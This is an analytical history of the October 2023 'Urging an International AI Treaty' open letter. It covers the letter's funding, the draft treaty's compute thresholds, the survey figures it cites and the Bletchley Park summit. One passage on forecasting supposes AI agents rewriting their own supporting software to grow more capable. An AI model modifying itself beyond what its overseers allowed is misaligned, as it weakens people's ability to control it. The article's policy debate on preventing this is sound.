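# The AI Treaty open letter of October 2023: its organisers, drafting and launch

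## Who started the campaign and how it was funded

The AI Treaty campaign was a small, largely volunteer effort to persuade governments to negotiate an international treaty on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Its main public product was an open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, which the organisers announced on 30 October 2023, two days before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The letter proposed worldwide limits on the computation used to train any one AI model, a joint safety laboratory, and a commission to monitor compliance. Tolga Bilge led the campaign. The launch announcement, PR Newswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), described him as a British superforecaster and a master's student in mathematics at the University of Bergen, in Norway.

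An open letter isn't binding, so its organisers hope that well-known signatories will attract press coverage and that the coverage will reach officials. Two letters earlier in 2023 had tried this for AI safety. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the developers carried on. Six months later Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that tech executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute still credited the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", which is probably a generous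 assessment of its own work.

In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*What open letters have been written about AI safety?*). This time Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed, and Meyer (2023) discussed the statement alongside the March pause letter in the *Fortune* article *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. The statement did not commit its signatories to a particular policy, which presumably made it easier for an AI executive to sign. The pause letter had specified a policy, a threshold and a length of time, and Bilge's campaign returned to that more demanding approach.

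### Forecasting a pause and a treaty

The idea came out of a forecasting exercise. Superforecasters are people whose predictions about world events have been unusually accurate. They give probabilities for many questions and are ranked by how well those probabilities match the outcomes. Bilge did this work for the Swift Centre, INFER and Good Judgment, earning about $1,000 a month in total, according to the project's page on Manifund, a website where donors publicly fund charitable projects.

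Bilge's profile at the RAND Forecasting Initiative lists 529 forecasts on 100 questions, but this count doesn't show how accurate they were. The dated entries shown are from around the turn of 2025, well after the letter. Bilge explained one 3% forecast by citing a speech by Xi Jinping on "reunification", and wrote that "3% probability events happen 3% of the time" in the box for reasons he might be wrong.

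Bilge also belonged to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. Before the campaign had any money, Samotsvety compared two policies that might reduce the risk from AI. The first, which the group labelled "Policy PAUSE", was the Future of Life Institute's six-month moratorium. The second was a draft treaty that would ban large training runs, dismantle large clusters of GPUs (the chips on which developers train AI models) and promote international cooperation on safety. The treaty was much stricter, since the moratorium would not require anyone to dismantle hardware.

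They also set their limits differently. "More powerful than GPT-4" is a judgement about what a system can do, which nobody can make with confidence before the system exists. A treaty can instead limit training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, which a developer can estimate before starting. Training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which outlines a much later treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also describes training thresholds in FLOP.

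Samotsvety used conditional forecasts, which compare how likely an outcome is with and without a given policy. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a separate two-day exercise from the same spring, in which about 20 forecasters and subject experts made similar estimates about AI policies. One question concerned "recursive self-improvement", in which AI agents built on language models rewrite their own supporting software to become more capable. Participants put the chance of this at 90% if governments did not restrict such systems' access to their own programming interfaces and 67% if they did, so they estimated that the restriction would lower the chance by 23 percentage points. They gave only a 7% chance that the restriction would be in place by 2027.

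Reading such a gap as the effect of the policy is risky, because the policy may itself be a response to a catastrophe. Workshop participants also gave the United States a 30% chance of restricting training compute by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, and 10% if none did. On those figures, news of a restriction should triple the odds that a catastrophe has already happened. The later safety record of a world with compute limits therefore reflects people's alarm after any such catastrophe as well as the limits themselves. The same applies to a treaty. Forecasters can try to correct for this, but a reader needs to see the exact question to know whether they did. The Manifund page describes Samotsvety's second policy as "the signing or implementation" of the treaty, and a forecast that assumes signing could differ considerably from one that assumes implementation.

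Samotsvety does not appear to have published the forecasts, so it is not publicly known whether it found the treaty better than the pause, or by how much. Readers of the Manifund page can ask for the treaty and the forecasts by e-mail, but the page gives no probabilities, and no public copy of them has turned up elsewhere. The launch announcement cites an opinion poll from nine countries but no forecast, although a favourable figure would have been useful there.

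### The $9,000 grant

Bilge next wanted to improve both the forecasts and the treaty. According to the Manifund page, the project also had wider aims. It was meant to draw attention to the need for international coordination, perhaps through a global moratorium, and to have a good model text ready when governments began drafting. Part of the work was identifying which provisions were worth pushing for.

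The budget came to $9,000. The largest share, $4,000, would go to forecasters, half for work they had already done and half for their next project. A professional web developer would get $2,000, Bilge and others would get $2,000 for their work on the treaty, and a year of web hosting would cost $1,000. The budget included nothing for publicity, travel or the time needed to recruit famous signatories.

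Until then, everyone had worked unpaid. Bilge had never received a grant. Samotsvety had received retrospective payment for a few earlier projects, including one on nuclear risk, but had no funding at the time.

The money came from Marcus Abramovitch, one of Manifund's "regrantors", who are given other donors' money to grant at their own discretion. *Announcing Manifund Regrants* describes a first group of 14, with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each, backed mainly by $1.5 million from an anonymous donor. In his profile, Abramovitch described himself as a former professional poker player and chemistry PhD student who was managing a crypto hedge fund. He has since become a statistician at the company Mechanize, according to *Who we'd like as regrantors*. The grant is slightly surprising because he wrote that he would rather fund direct work, such as detecting deception in AI systems, than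 somebody doing research on a laptop for a year.

Abramovitch published seven reasons for the grant and did not mention a treaty or an open letter in any of them. He thought conditional forecasts of policy effects were among the best uses of forecasters' time, and he wanted to encourage more of them and see the results put to practical use. He also thought that Bilge seemed bright and that the project cost very little for what it might achieve, and he hoped Bilge would do much more of this work after graduating. Abramovitch wrote that he knew of nobody else trying to quantify the effects of different AI policies, but Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute had published the results of such an attempt in May. His hope for Bilge's career was at least partly fulfilled, as Bilge now describes himself as an AI policy researcher at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of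 superintelligence.

He believed that "an order of magnitude too much funding" was going to forecasting, though he mainly meant blind funding for forecasting platforms. He also doubted that forecasters could do much on questions like these beyond guessing and attaching numbers that make the guess look credible. The workshop's own caveats give this doubt some support. Aldred noted that an average of five or six people had answered each question, and asked readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative. The natural reply would have been to publish Samotsvety's forecasts with the reasoning behind them, but apparently nobody did.

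He paid the full amount anyway. He explained that everyone was working for free or below market rates, and that he did not want paying for past forecasts to come at the expense of future ones. The sum was modest by his standards, as earlier that year he had given $25,000 to one independent safety researcher and $15,000 to a project on steering AI models.

The money probably arrived in August 2023, about ten weeks before the launch, though Manifund gives no calendar date for the payment. In November 2026 its ledger dated the donation only as "over 3 years ago", and placed it after Abramovitch's grant to a project called Scoping Developmental Interpretability and before his grant to Apollo Research, a safety organisation. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, a newsletter from just after 30 July 2023, lists the interpretability project among its new grants but does not mention Bilge's.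 *Regranting in 2026* places the regrantors' payments to Apollo between August and December 2023. The newsletter already counted Apollo as funded, however, so the ledger may lag behind the decisions it records. A secondary database dates the donation to 20 August.

### A warning about open letters

Austin Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, thought that publishing a forecast of a treaty's effects could be very helpful, but he was more sceptical about the open letter. He urged Bilge to work with others in AI governance, since he otherwise expected the letter's impact "to be ~nil". He acknowledged that this might already be the plan. Bilge replied that the group had already begun doing so and would not go ahead with the letter "without significant support from AI safety and governance people". He agreed that the letter would otherwise be extremely unlikely to succeed.

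Chen had good reason for the warning. The pause letter had gathered 30,000 names without producing a pause, and a student with a $9,000 budget could not expect to do better alone. Open letters on AI risk were also "amassing", as The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023) reported on 24 October. Bilge kept to his condition: when the letter appeared, its signatories included Tegmark and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Such support gets a letter noticed but may not move a government, and neither man claimed that it would.

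Manifund asks how a project might fail or do harm, and the campaign's answers include two harms that could happen only if it succeeded. First, it might speed up the drive towards an early treaty, and governments might then settle for a much weaker text than Bilge's group was proposing, which would make a strong treaty harder to get later. Second, governments might agree to a strong treaty and set up its institutions, but people with bad motives or bad incentives might then capture them. This second risk grows with the strength of the treaty, because such people would have more reason to capture a body that can dismantle GPU clusters than one that only collects reports.

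The answer about plain failure was "Doesn't get a lot of traction", which was by far the most likely of the three. The participants in the May workshop gave only a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring mutual transparency about large training runs. Mutual transparency is about the mildest requirement an AI treaty could have, and falls far short of what Samotsvety had been asked to consider.

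### The people

The Manifund page names three people besides Bilge who were to help spread the results of the forecasts and put them into practice: Siméon Campos, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez. It credits each with a track record in the area but gives no details. Wasil's work includes a 2023 paper with Andrea Miotti on policies against extinction risk, which is cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals. ControlAI lists Miotti as its founder and chief executive, and Bilge among its staff.

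By the launch the published team had changed. PR Newswire's text names Bilge as leader of the initiative and as lead author of the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), the draft treaty. The other members it lists are:

- Eli Lifland, co-founder of Samotsvety
- Jonathan Mann, a cybersecurity architect
- Molly Hickman, a data scientist at the Forecasting Research Institute
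- Siméon Campos, co-founder of SaferAI, a risk management organisation that works on European AI standards

Only Bilge and Campos appear on both lists. Wasil and Jimenez are missing from the second, and neither document gives a reason. The documents also don't show how the organisers divided the $2,000 for treaty work, which the budget assigns to "Tolga's and others' work".

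## Writing the draft treaty and the open letter

Bilge's group wrote a draft treaty, TAISC, and a short open letter asking governments to begin negotiating. TAISC includes numerical limits and named institutions, and negotiators could use it as a starting point. The group already had a draft of the treaty when it applied for its grant on Manifund, but the letter was still only a plan.

The open letter and the draft treaty suit different readers. A prominent scientist can read a short letter in a few minutes and agree with it, but will almost certainly object to something in a full treaty. An official who wants to know what a treaty would require will learn very little from a letter.

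Bilge was the lead author of TAISC, so he presumably had co-authors, but PR Newswire's list of the team doesn't identify them or the person who drafted the letter. Bilge is the obvious candidate because he led the initiative. He may have had help from the AI governance specialists whose support he was seeking that summer, but this is a guess.

### The treaty's two limits

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten explain TAISC's mechanism in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. They describe the text as it stood in 2025, and its figures may have been different when the letter came out in October 2023. They thank Bilge for his insights, so they are less likely to have misread him.

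The lower limit is 10²³ FLOP. Only an internationally run Joint AI Safety Laboratory could develop models above it. The laboratory would also do research on AI safety and on "the alignment problem", the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend. The upper limit is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 250 times the lower limit, and nobody, including the laboratory, could train a model above it. The treaty would also create an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission to oversee the arrangement.

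Some other proposals would let companies train large models under supervision within a middle band. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, for instance, have proposed regulating models from 10²¹ FLOP and reserving those above 10²⁴ for a joint institution. But in TAISC, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten, regulation and the laboratory's monopoly both begin at 10²³. TAISC's upper limit is also strict. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would lift a similar ban once "adequate safety and control mechanisms become available", but the review gives no such condition for TAISC's ban.

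The older description on Manifund has no numbers, but the two limits look like a more detailed version of its ban on large training runs. It is less clear what happened to the plan to dismantle GPU clusters. Under a training limit alone, companies would keep their chips, so if their state left the treaty, they could start a forbidden run the next day. Dismantling the clusters would force them to rebuild first and give other governments time to react. It would also destroy hardware that people use for plenty of harmless work, so it was probably the hardest provision to win support for.

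### Where real models would fall

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a model as six times its number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, about three times TAISC's lower limit. A company that repeated GPT-3's training in 2023 would have broken the treaty.

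OpenAI has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than 200 times the lower limit but just under the upper one. The joint laboratory could therefore have trained GPT-4, but not a much larger model. The drafters may have wanted to stop the laboratory at roughly the point where the Future of Life Institute's pause letter would have stopped everybody.

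*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the largest training run to date at 10²⁶ FLOP, four times TAISC's upper limit. The leading models of 2026 very likely used at least as much, so TAISC would have prohibited anyone from training them.

The lower limit of 10²³ FLOP would also affect people far from the leading companies. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10²³ FLOP takes about 70,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. A well-funded university laboratory could afford this. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, gives as one argument for compute thresholds that they spare small firms, universities and individual researchers, because training a cutting-edge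 model costs millions of dollars. That is true of a threshold near the frontier, but 10²³ FLOP is far below it.

A fixed limit also weakens with time, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. The letter therefore calls for a procedure to lower the thresholds. If, for illustration, algorithms become twice as efficient every eight months, a limit that starts at *T* has to fall to *T* / 2^(*m*/8) after *m* months to keep the same models out of reach. After two years, or three doublings, a limit of 10²³ FLOP would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²² FLOP. That is close to the 10²² FLOP threshold in a later treaty draft, *Article IV* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, below which anyone could train without approval.

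If nobody lowered the limit, then at the same illustrative rate a company could legally train the equivalent of GPT-3 after about 13 months, and the equivalent of GPT-4 after a little over five years. Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have states meet at least once a year to revise the threshold. In a year, a developer working at the limit would gain a factor of 2.8. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield, Martin and Barten also cite, suggest revising the threshold as often as every couple of months, which would cut the gain between revisions to a factor of about 1.2.

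One drawback of lowering the limit is that inspectors would have to look for ever smaller projects. At the chip prices above, a run of 1.25 × 10²² FLOP costs about $17,000. A treaty that at first restrained a few dozen companies could eventually require inspectors to monitor anyone with a modest research budget.

### Compute as a stand-in for risk

The main objection to compute limits is that compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, a pattern that researchers call "scaling laws", but the pattern is drawn from past data and may not hold. A more capable model also isn't necessarily more dangerous. A small model trained on data about pathogens might be worse than a much larger one trained on novels. Researchers also disagree about what to count. Some would include only the main training run, while others would add the compute used to refine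 a model afterwards or to run it. The letter refers only to compute used in training, so a developer could stay within its limits and still improve results by letting the finished model work for longer on each problem.

The usual reply accepts most of this. The Institute for Law & AI recommends treating a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and Heim and Koessler call it an "initial filter". A filter can be crude because a developer whose harmless model is caught only has to complete some paperwork before continuing.

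The alternatives to compute have problems too. Heim and Koessler consider a model's architecture hard to quantify and see no standard way to measure the quality of its data. PauseAI, a campaign group, would include models that people expect to be more capable than GPT-4, but concedes that capabilities are hard to predict. Developers can at least estimate compute in advance, and outsiders can monitor AI chips. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives both as main arguments for using compute.

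The argument that compute thresholds serve as a filter fits existing laws better than it fits TAISC. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is classed as having "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. In both cases the developer could still train the model. Under TAISC, only the joint laboratory could train above 10²³ FLOP, so a company could not go ahead by passing further scrutiny. The treaty would therefore stop companies from training harmless models above the threshold too, which would be a real loss.

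TAISC's supporters need a different defence. A reasonable one is that a filter is useful only if a later test can separate safe models from dangerous ones, and no such test exists. Scholefield, Martin and Barten explain that small changes to the wording of a question can alter a model's score considerably, and that nobody can anticipate every way in which a system might do harm. The UK's AI Safety Institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Somebody who thinks that one mistake could be fatal might therefore prefer a crude limit to a careful examination that can't give a reliable answer. This argument is much stronger for the upper limit than for the lower one, because it is hard to believe that a repeat of GPT-3, which the public had been using for years, needed an international monopoly.

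### What the letter asks for

The letter's signatories call on governments to respond to potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, naming misuse, systemic risks and loss of control. Misuse covers deliberate harm, such as a cyber attack, and loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop a system. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society and include damage to the labour market. Scholefield, Martin and Barten exclude systemic risks from their review because the treaty proposals it covers, including TAISC, are "not directly applicable" to them. The letter therefore covers a wider range of dangers than its remedies do, since a cap on training compute, for example, would do little for people who have already lost jobs to existing models.

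The treaty's central aim would be to stop AI systems from growing ever more capable without any control, and to keep the good they can do. The letter suggests four components:

- **Global compute thresholds**, which would limit the compute used to train any one model and come down as algorithms improve.
- **A CERN for AI Safety**, a joint laboratory modelled on the European physics centre, where countries would pool money and expertise for safety research and for developing AI safely.
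- **Safe APIs**, meaning access to AI models whose capabilities stay within estimated safe limits. An API, or application programming interface, is the connection through which other software uses a model.
- **A compliance commission**, which would monitor whether states were keeping to the treaty.

The safe APIs give countries a reason to join the treaty. A country that gives up the right to train large models needs some assurance that it can still use them, and the signatories hope that shared access will weaken the incentive to race. The launch announcement left out the APIs and listed only the other three components.

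The comparison to CERN makes the laboratory sound less restrictive than the one TAISC proposes. CERN has no exclusive right to build particle accelerators, whereas TAISC's laboratory would be the only place in the world where anyone could train a model above 10²³ FLOP. A signatory could easily support a laboratory like CERN and still reject TAISC's.

The PR Newswire release offers the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for the commission. The IAEA sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The precedent is encouraging, but it developed slowly. Governments approved the agency's statute in 1956, and its mandate grew under the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1968. The letter's signatories wanted a single agreement to cover both the limits and the inspectors.

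Their immediate request was only that governments set up a working group at the Bletchley Park summit, with broad international support, to develop a blueprint for the treaty. Bilge's group already had its own blueprint, TAISC, which PR Newswire calls "a first attempt", but people could sign the letter without endorsing it.

### Leaving out the number

The four components don't specify a figure for the compute threshold, which countries would have to join before the limits took effect, or what the commission could do to a state that broke them. No organiser appears to have explained these gaps, but the most likely reason is that people would be more willing to sign a vaguer letter.

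The signatories' statements support this reading. Yoshua Bengio wrote in the announcement that companies whose systems go "beyond some level of computational capability should be demonstrably safe". Under that standard, a company that could demonstrate safety would presumably be free to continue, whereas TAISC offers companies no such route. The signatories also included a board member of Anthropic and a senior researcher at Google DeepMind. Both companies were training models far above 10²³ FLOP, so signing a letter that included that number would have meant calling for an end to their own organisations' main work.

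A precise demand doesn't always put people off, since the pause letter set its limit at GPT-4 and still collected more than 30,000 signatures. But that limit let every company keep what it had already built, while TAISC's lower limit was below a model from 2020. There was also a technical case for not giving a figure, because any figure would soon have been out of date and the working group would have had better information.

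The lack of a number in the letter was still a serious weakness. Biden signed his executive order on the day the organisers announced the letter, and its reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was a thousand times TAISC's lower limit. A government could have proposed a worldwide cap at that level, which almost no developer had yet reached, and claimed to be doing what the letter asked. The organisers had already worried on Manifund about ending up with a weak treaty, but the letter did nothing to prevent one. Even an upper bound, such as "no higher than GPT-4", would have ruled out the weakest versions, probably without losing many signatures.

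### "Half of AI researchers"

According to the open letter, half of AI researchers see a more than 10% chance that AI will lead to human extinction or a similar catastrophe. This figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2021 and received 738 responses, a rate of 17%.

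The survey asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 14%. A quarter of respondents gave it 0%, and 48% gave it at least 10%.

The letter's claim is close to that last figure but stronger in several small ways. It rounds 48% up to half. It changes "at least 10%" to "more than 10%", which matters because people answering such questions tend to choose round numbers, and many of the 48% may have written exactly 10. It also drops the assumption that such machines will exist. "Extremely bad" could include outcomes short of extinction, although AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* guesses that much of this answer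 refers to disasters on that scale.

AI Impacts tested this by asking random subsets of the respondents more explicit questions. One asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5%, so at least half of this group answered 5% or less, and the letter's claim is false for them. Another asked for the probability of the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI. The median was 10%, so at least half answered 10% or more, and the claim is nearly true. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. AI Impacts suggests that the reversal may be noise, or that a more detailed story may have seemed more likely.

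It would have been fair to say that nearly half of the researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more. That claim is almost as alarming and would have been easier to defend.

AI Impacts ran a larger survey from 5 to 24 October 2023, which ended six days before the launch, too late for the organisers to use. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. IFLScience quotes the survey team as putting the share at 41.2% to 51.4% on the questions that named extinction or severe disempowerment, and 38% on the "extremely bad" question. In the quoted passage, the team makes the same mistake as the letter, writing "greater than 10 percent"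 instead of "at least 10 percent" for the first range.

The 38% is the figure to compare with 2022's 48% because both surveys asked the same question. The share fell ten percentage points in a year when AI risk was constantly in the news. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the fall. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to the plain extinction question was again 5%, with a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 answers.

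Critics often object that worried people are more likely to answer these surveys, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the median. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may instead include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. The numbers are still guesses. The same 2023 respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect every occupation to be automatable until 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

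AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not yet released the results when it wrote the *FAQ* in 2025. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a more recent survey of AI researchers that covered policy. More than half of those questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. That statistic would have been more useful than a probability of extinction in a letter calling for government limits on training.

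## Choosing the summit and recruiting signatories

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the AI Safety Summit on 7 June 2023, during a trip to the United States. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, promised that countries, companies and researchers would agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most serious risks from AI, and cited the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction from the week before. According to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023), Sunak planned to use a speech on 12 June to present Britain as a possible home for a global AI regulator. Anyone with a draft AI treaty could reasonably have taken this as encouragement.

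On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the summit. It wanted participants to reach a shared understanding of the risks, find a way to keep cooperating internationally, settle what individual developers should do about safety, identify areas for joint research, and show the good that safe AI could do. A working group on a treaty would have fitted easily under the second objective, which included support for "national and international frameworks".

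The UK government's guidance page *AI Safety Summit* (2023) limited the summit to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the time. It focused on misuse and loss of control, two of the three dangers in the AI Treaty letter. Officials left most of the third, systemic risk, to existing international bodies, which they thought were better placed to handle problems such as bias and mass automation.

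They also limited the summit to around 100 participants, to keep the discussion small. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees has 120 entries: 27 governments other than the UK's, seven multilateral bodies, 40 mostly commercial organisations, and 46 from academia and civil society. Either the limit was loose or some people represented more than one organisation.

### The invitation to China

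China was the most disputed guest. VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* reported that James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, defended the invitation in September by arguing that Britain could not protect its public from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked Sunak to withdraw it. HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit* quoted her letter, in which she argued that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person" would expect it to keep to anything agreed at the summit. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) noted that other members of Sunak's party had also criticised the invitation.

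Sunak kept to his decision to invite China. On 26 October his deputy, Oliver Dowden, confirmed that China had accepted, but said he would "wait and see" whether its delegates came, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). The official list included the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent.

Truss's objection is a much more serious problem for a treaty than for a summit. Countries lose very little if another country signs a joint statement and ignores it, but if it signs a cap on training compute and secretly trains a larger model, those that obeyed have held back their own companies for nothing. The campaign's answer was the compliance commission. In the PR Newswire release, Bilge also urged Washington and Beijing to stop quarrelling and work together on regulation, which is probably more than a treaty needs. The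 United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties while they were enemies, and relied on being able to check each other's weapons.

### What the government had ruled out

By October the British plan was more modest than Sunak's June speech. According to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*, Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, wrote on 3 October that the event was not about setting up a new international institution. The AI Treaty letter proposed two, the laboratory and the commission. Sunak's advisers had travelled to China, the EU and the United States to negotiate a joint statement.

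Judging by the document list on the AI Safety Summit (2023) website, the summit's programme dates from 16 October. On 19 October, Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg report that attendees already had a draft of the joint statement. The draft described AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Officials were trying to settle the final wording.

On 26 October, four days before the letter came out, Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate." He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He wanted the other countries to agree to the first international statement on the nature of AI's risks and to a global expert panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), that would report on the state of AI science. He also announced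 a UK AI Safety Institute to test new models. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) concluded the same day that the summit would not produce a new international regulatory framework, though it could be a first step.

The comparison with the IPCC gave treaty supporters some hope. Governments created that panel in 1988 and adopted the UN's climate convention in 1992, so an expert panel can help lead to a treaty. But the process took four years, and the letter's signatories wanted work on their blueprint to begin at once.

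Officials had also consulted outsiders at two dozen events before the summit. In the UK government's summary of these discussions, participants regarded international collaboration on regulation as critical, which favoured the campaign. The summary also records support for regulating outcomes instead of technologies, because rules tied to one technique soon go out of date. The summary isn't presented as a consensus, but it suggests that the campaign's main proposal, a compute threshold, would have met resistance as a rule of this kind, even from people who supported international rules.

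### Why the organisers launched at the end of October

The organisers' only stated reason for addressing the summit was that they wanted governments to set up the treaty working group there. In the PR Newswire release, they also urged countries to take part in discussions about a treaty as the summit approached. They did not explain why they launched the letter two days before the summit rather than earlier.

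The other likely reasons are inferences. Reporters from many countries were about to spend a week writing about AI safety, and a campaign with no publicity budget could not have created such an occasion itself. Ministers or officials from the United States and China would be in the same building. Recruiting well-known signatories also takes time, and Bilge had told Manifund that he would not publish without them.

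The project almost certainly came before the plan to use the summit. Samotsvety's forecasters had already assessed a draft treaty when Bilge applied for money. He did not mention the summit in his Manifund application, *Forecasting Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*. He wanted a good model text to be ready "once the international community does begin working on it", which suggests he thought negotiations were still some way off.

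The application has no calendar date. The grant probably arrived around 20 August, more than ten weeks after Sunak's announcement, so Bilge could well have known about the summit when he applied and may have seen no need to mention it. But the most natural reading is that he began with the treaty, added the letter to promote it, and settled on the summit during the late summer or autumn.

The date was good for publicity but too late for the letter's one immediate request, a working group. Such a group needs members, a chair and a mandate, and delegates rarely agree to these without instructions from home. The time to ask was between early September, when the government published its objectives, and mid-October, when the draft statement was circulating. The organisers might have lobbied officials privately in those weeks, but there is no sign that they did. They could argue that an earlier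 letter would have had fewer famous names and that officials would have ignored it. They could also say that they never expected to get the working group that week and wanted to get people discussing the idea of a treaty.

### The signatories

It is unclear how many people had signed by the launch or how many signed later. The organisers listed 12 "highly notable" signatories in the release but gave no total, and they did not explain how they had recruited them.

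Yoshua Bengio brought the most scientific authority to the letter. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the organisers called him the most cited computer scientist of all time. Bart Selman also lent it authority as a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional body.

Yi Zeng's signature showed that the idea of a treaty had some support among Chinese researchers, which was useful in a week when British politicians were arguing about whether China should attend the summit. It did not commit the Chinese government to anything. Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had spoken in July at the UN Security Council's first briefing on AI, which Britain had convened, and had called for global action "starting from AI major powers". The organisers described him as "the leading expert" on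 AI safety and governance in China, which was something of an overstatement given how many other Chinese scientists worked on the subject.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Connor Leahy, the chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, had seats at the summit. They could raise the treaty with ministers there, which probably helped a letter aimed at one meeting more than several hundred extra signatures would have. The organisers said that "several" signatories had been invited or sat on the UN's new advisory body on AI, but did not name them all. The official list includes Bengio's institute, Mila, and Zeng's academy, but does not name individuals.

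Victoria Krakovna was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Luke Muehlhauser sat on the board of Anthropic. Their names made it harder to dismiss the letter as the work of people who knew nothing about building AI. Muehlhauser's connection to Anthropic was looser than the release implied, since his main job was at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, a list for a later appeal, gives his position there as director of AI governance and policy. Neither he nor Krakovna supplied a statement, and neither company signed.

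Geoffrey Odlum was the only one of the 12 the organisers presented as a diplomat. He had worked on nuclear non-proliferation for the United States and had been a director at its National Security Council. He called the proposal "feasible, practical, and achievable" and blamed a lack of political will for the absence of a treaty. He cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons as evidence that treaties can set verifiable rules for dangerous technologies.

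The first two are reasonable examples, as both have inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor one because it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. A training run is also closer to a biology laboratory than to a missile silo in that the same equipment serves both harmless and forbidden purposes. Odlum's experience was an asset to the campaign, but his examples should have made him less confident about verification.

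Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had testified to the US Senate alongside Sam Altman, wrote, "No letter is perfect, but I love the way that this one calls for ..." He was mostly enthusiastic about the joint laboratory, because he had been calling for a CERN for AI since 2017.

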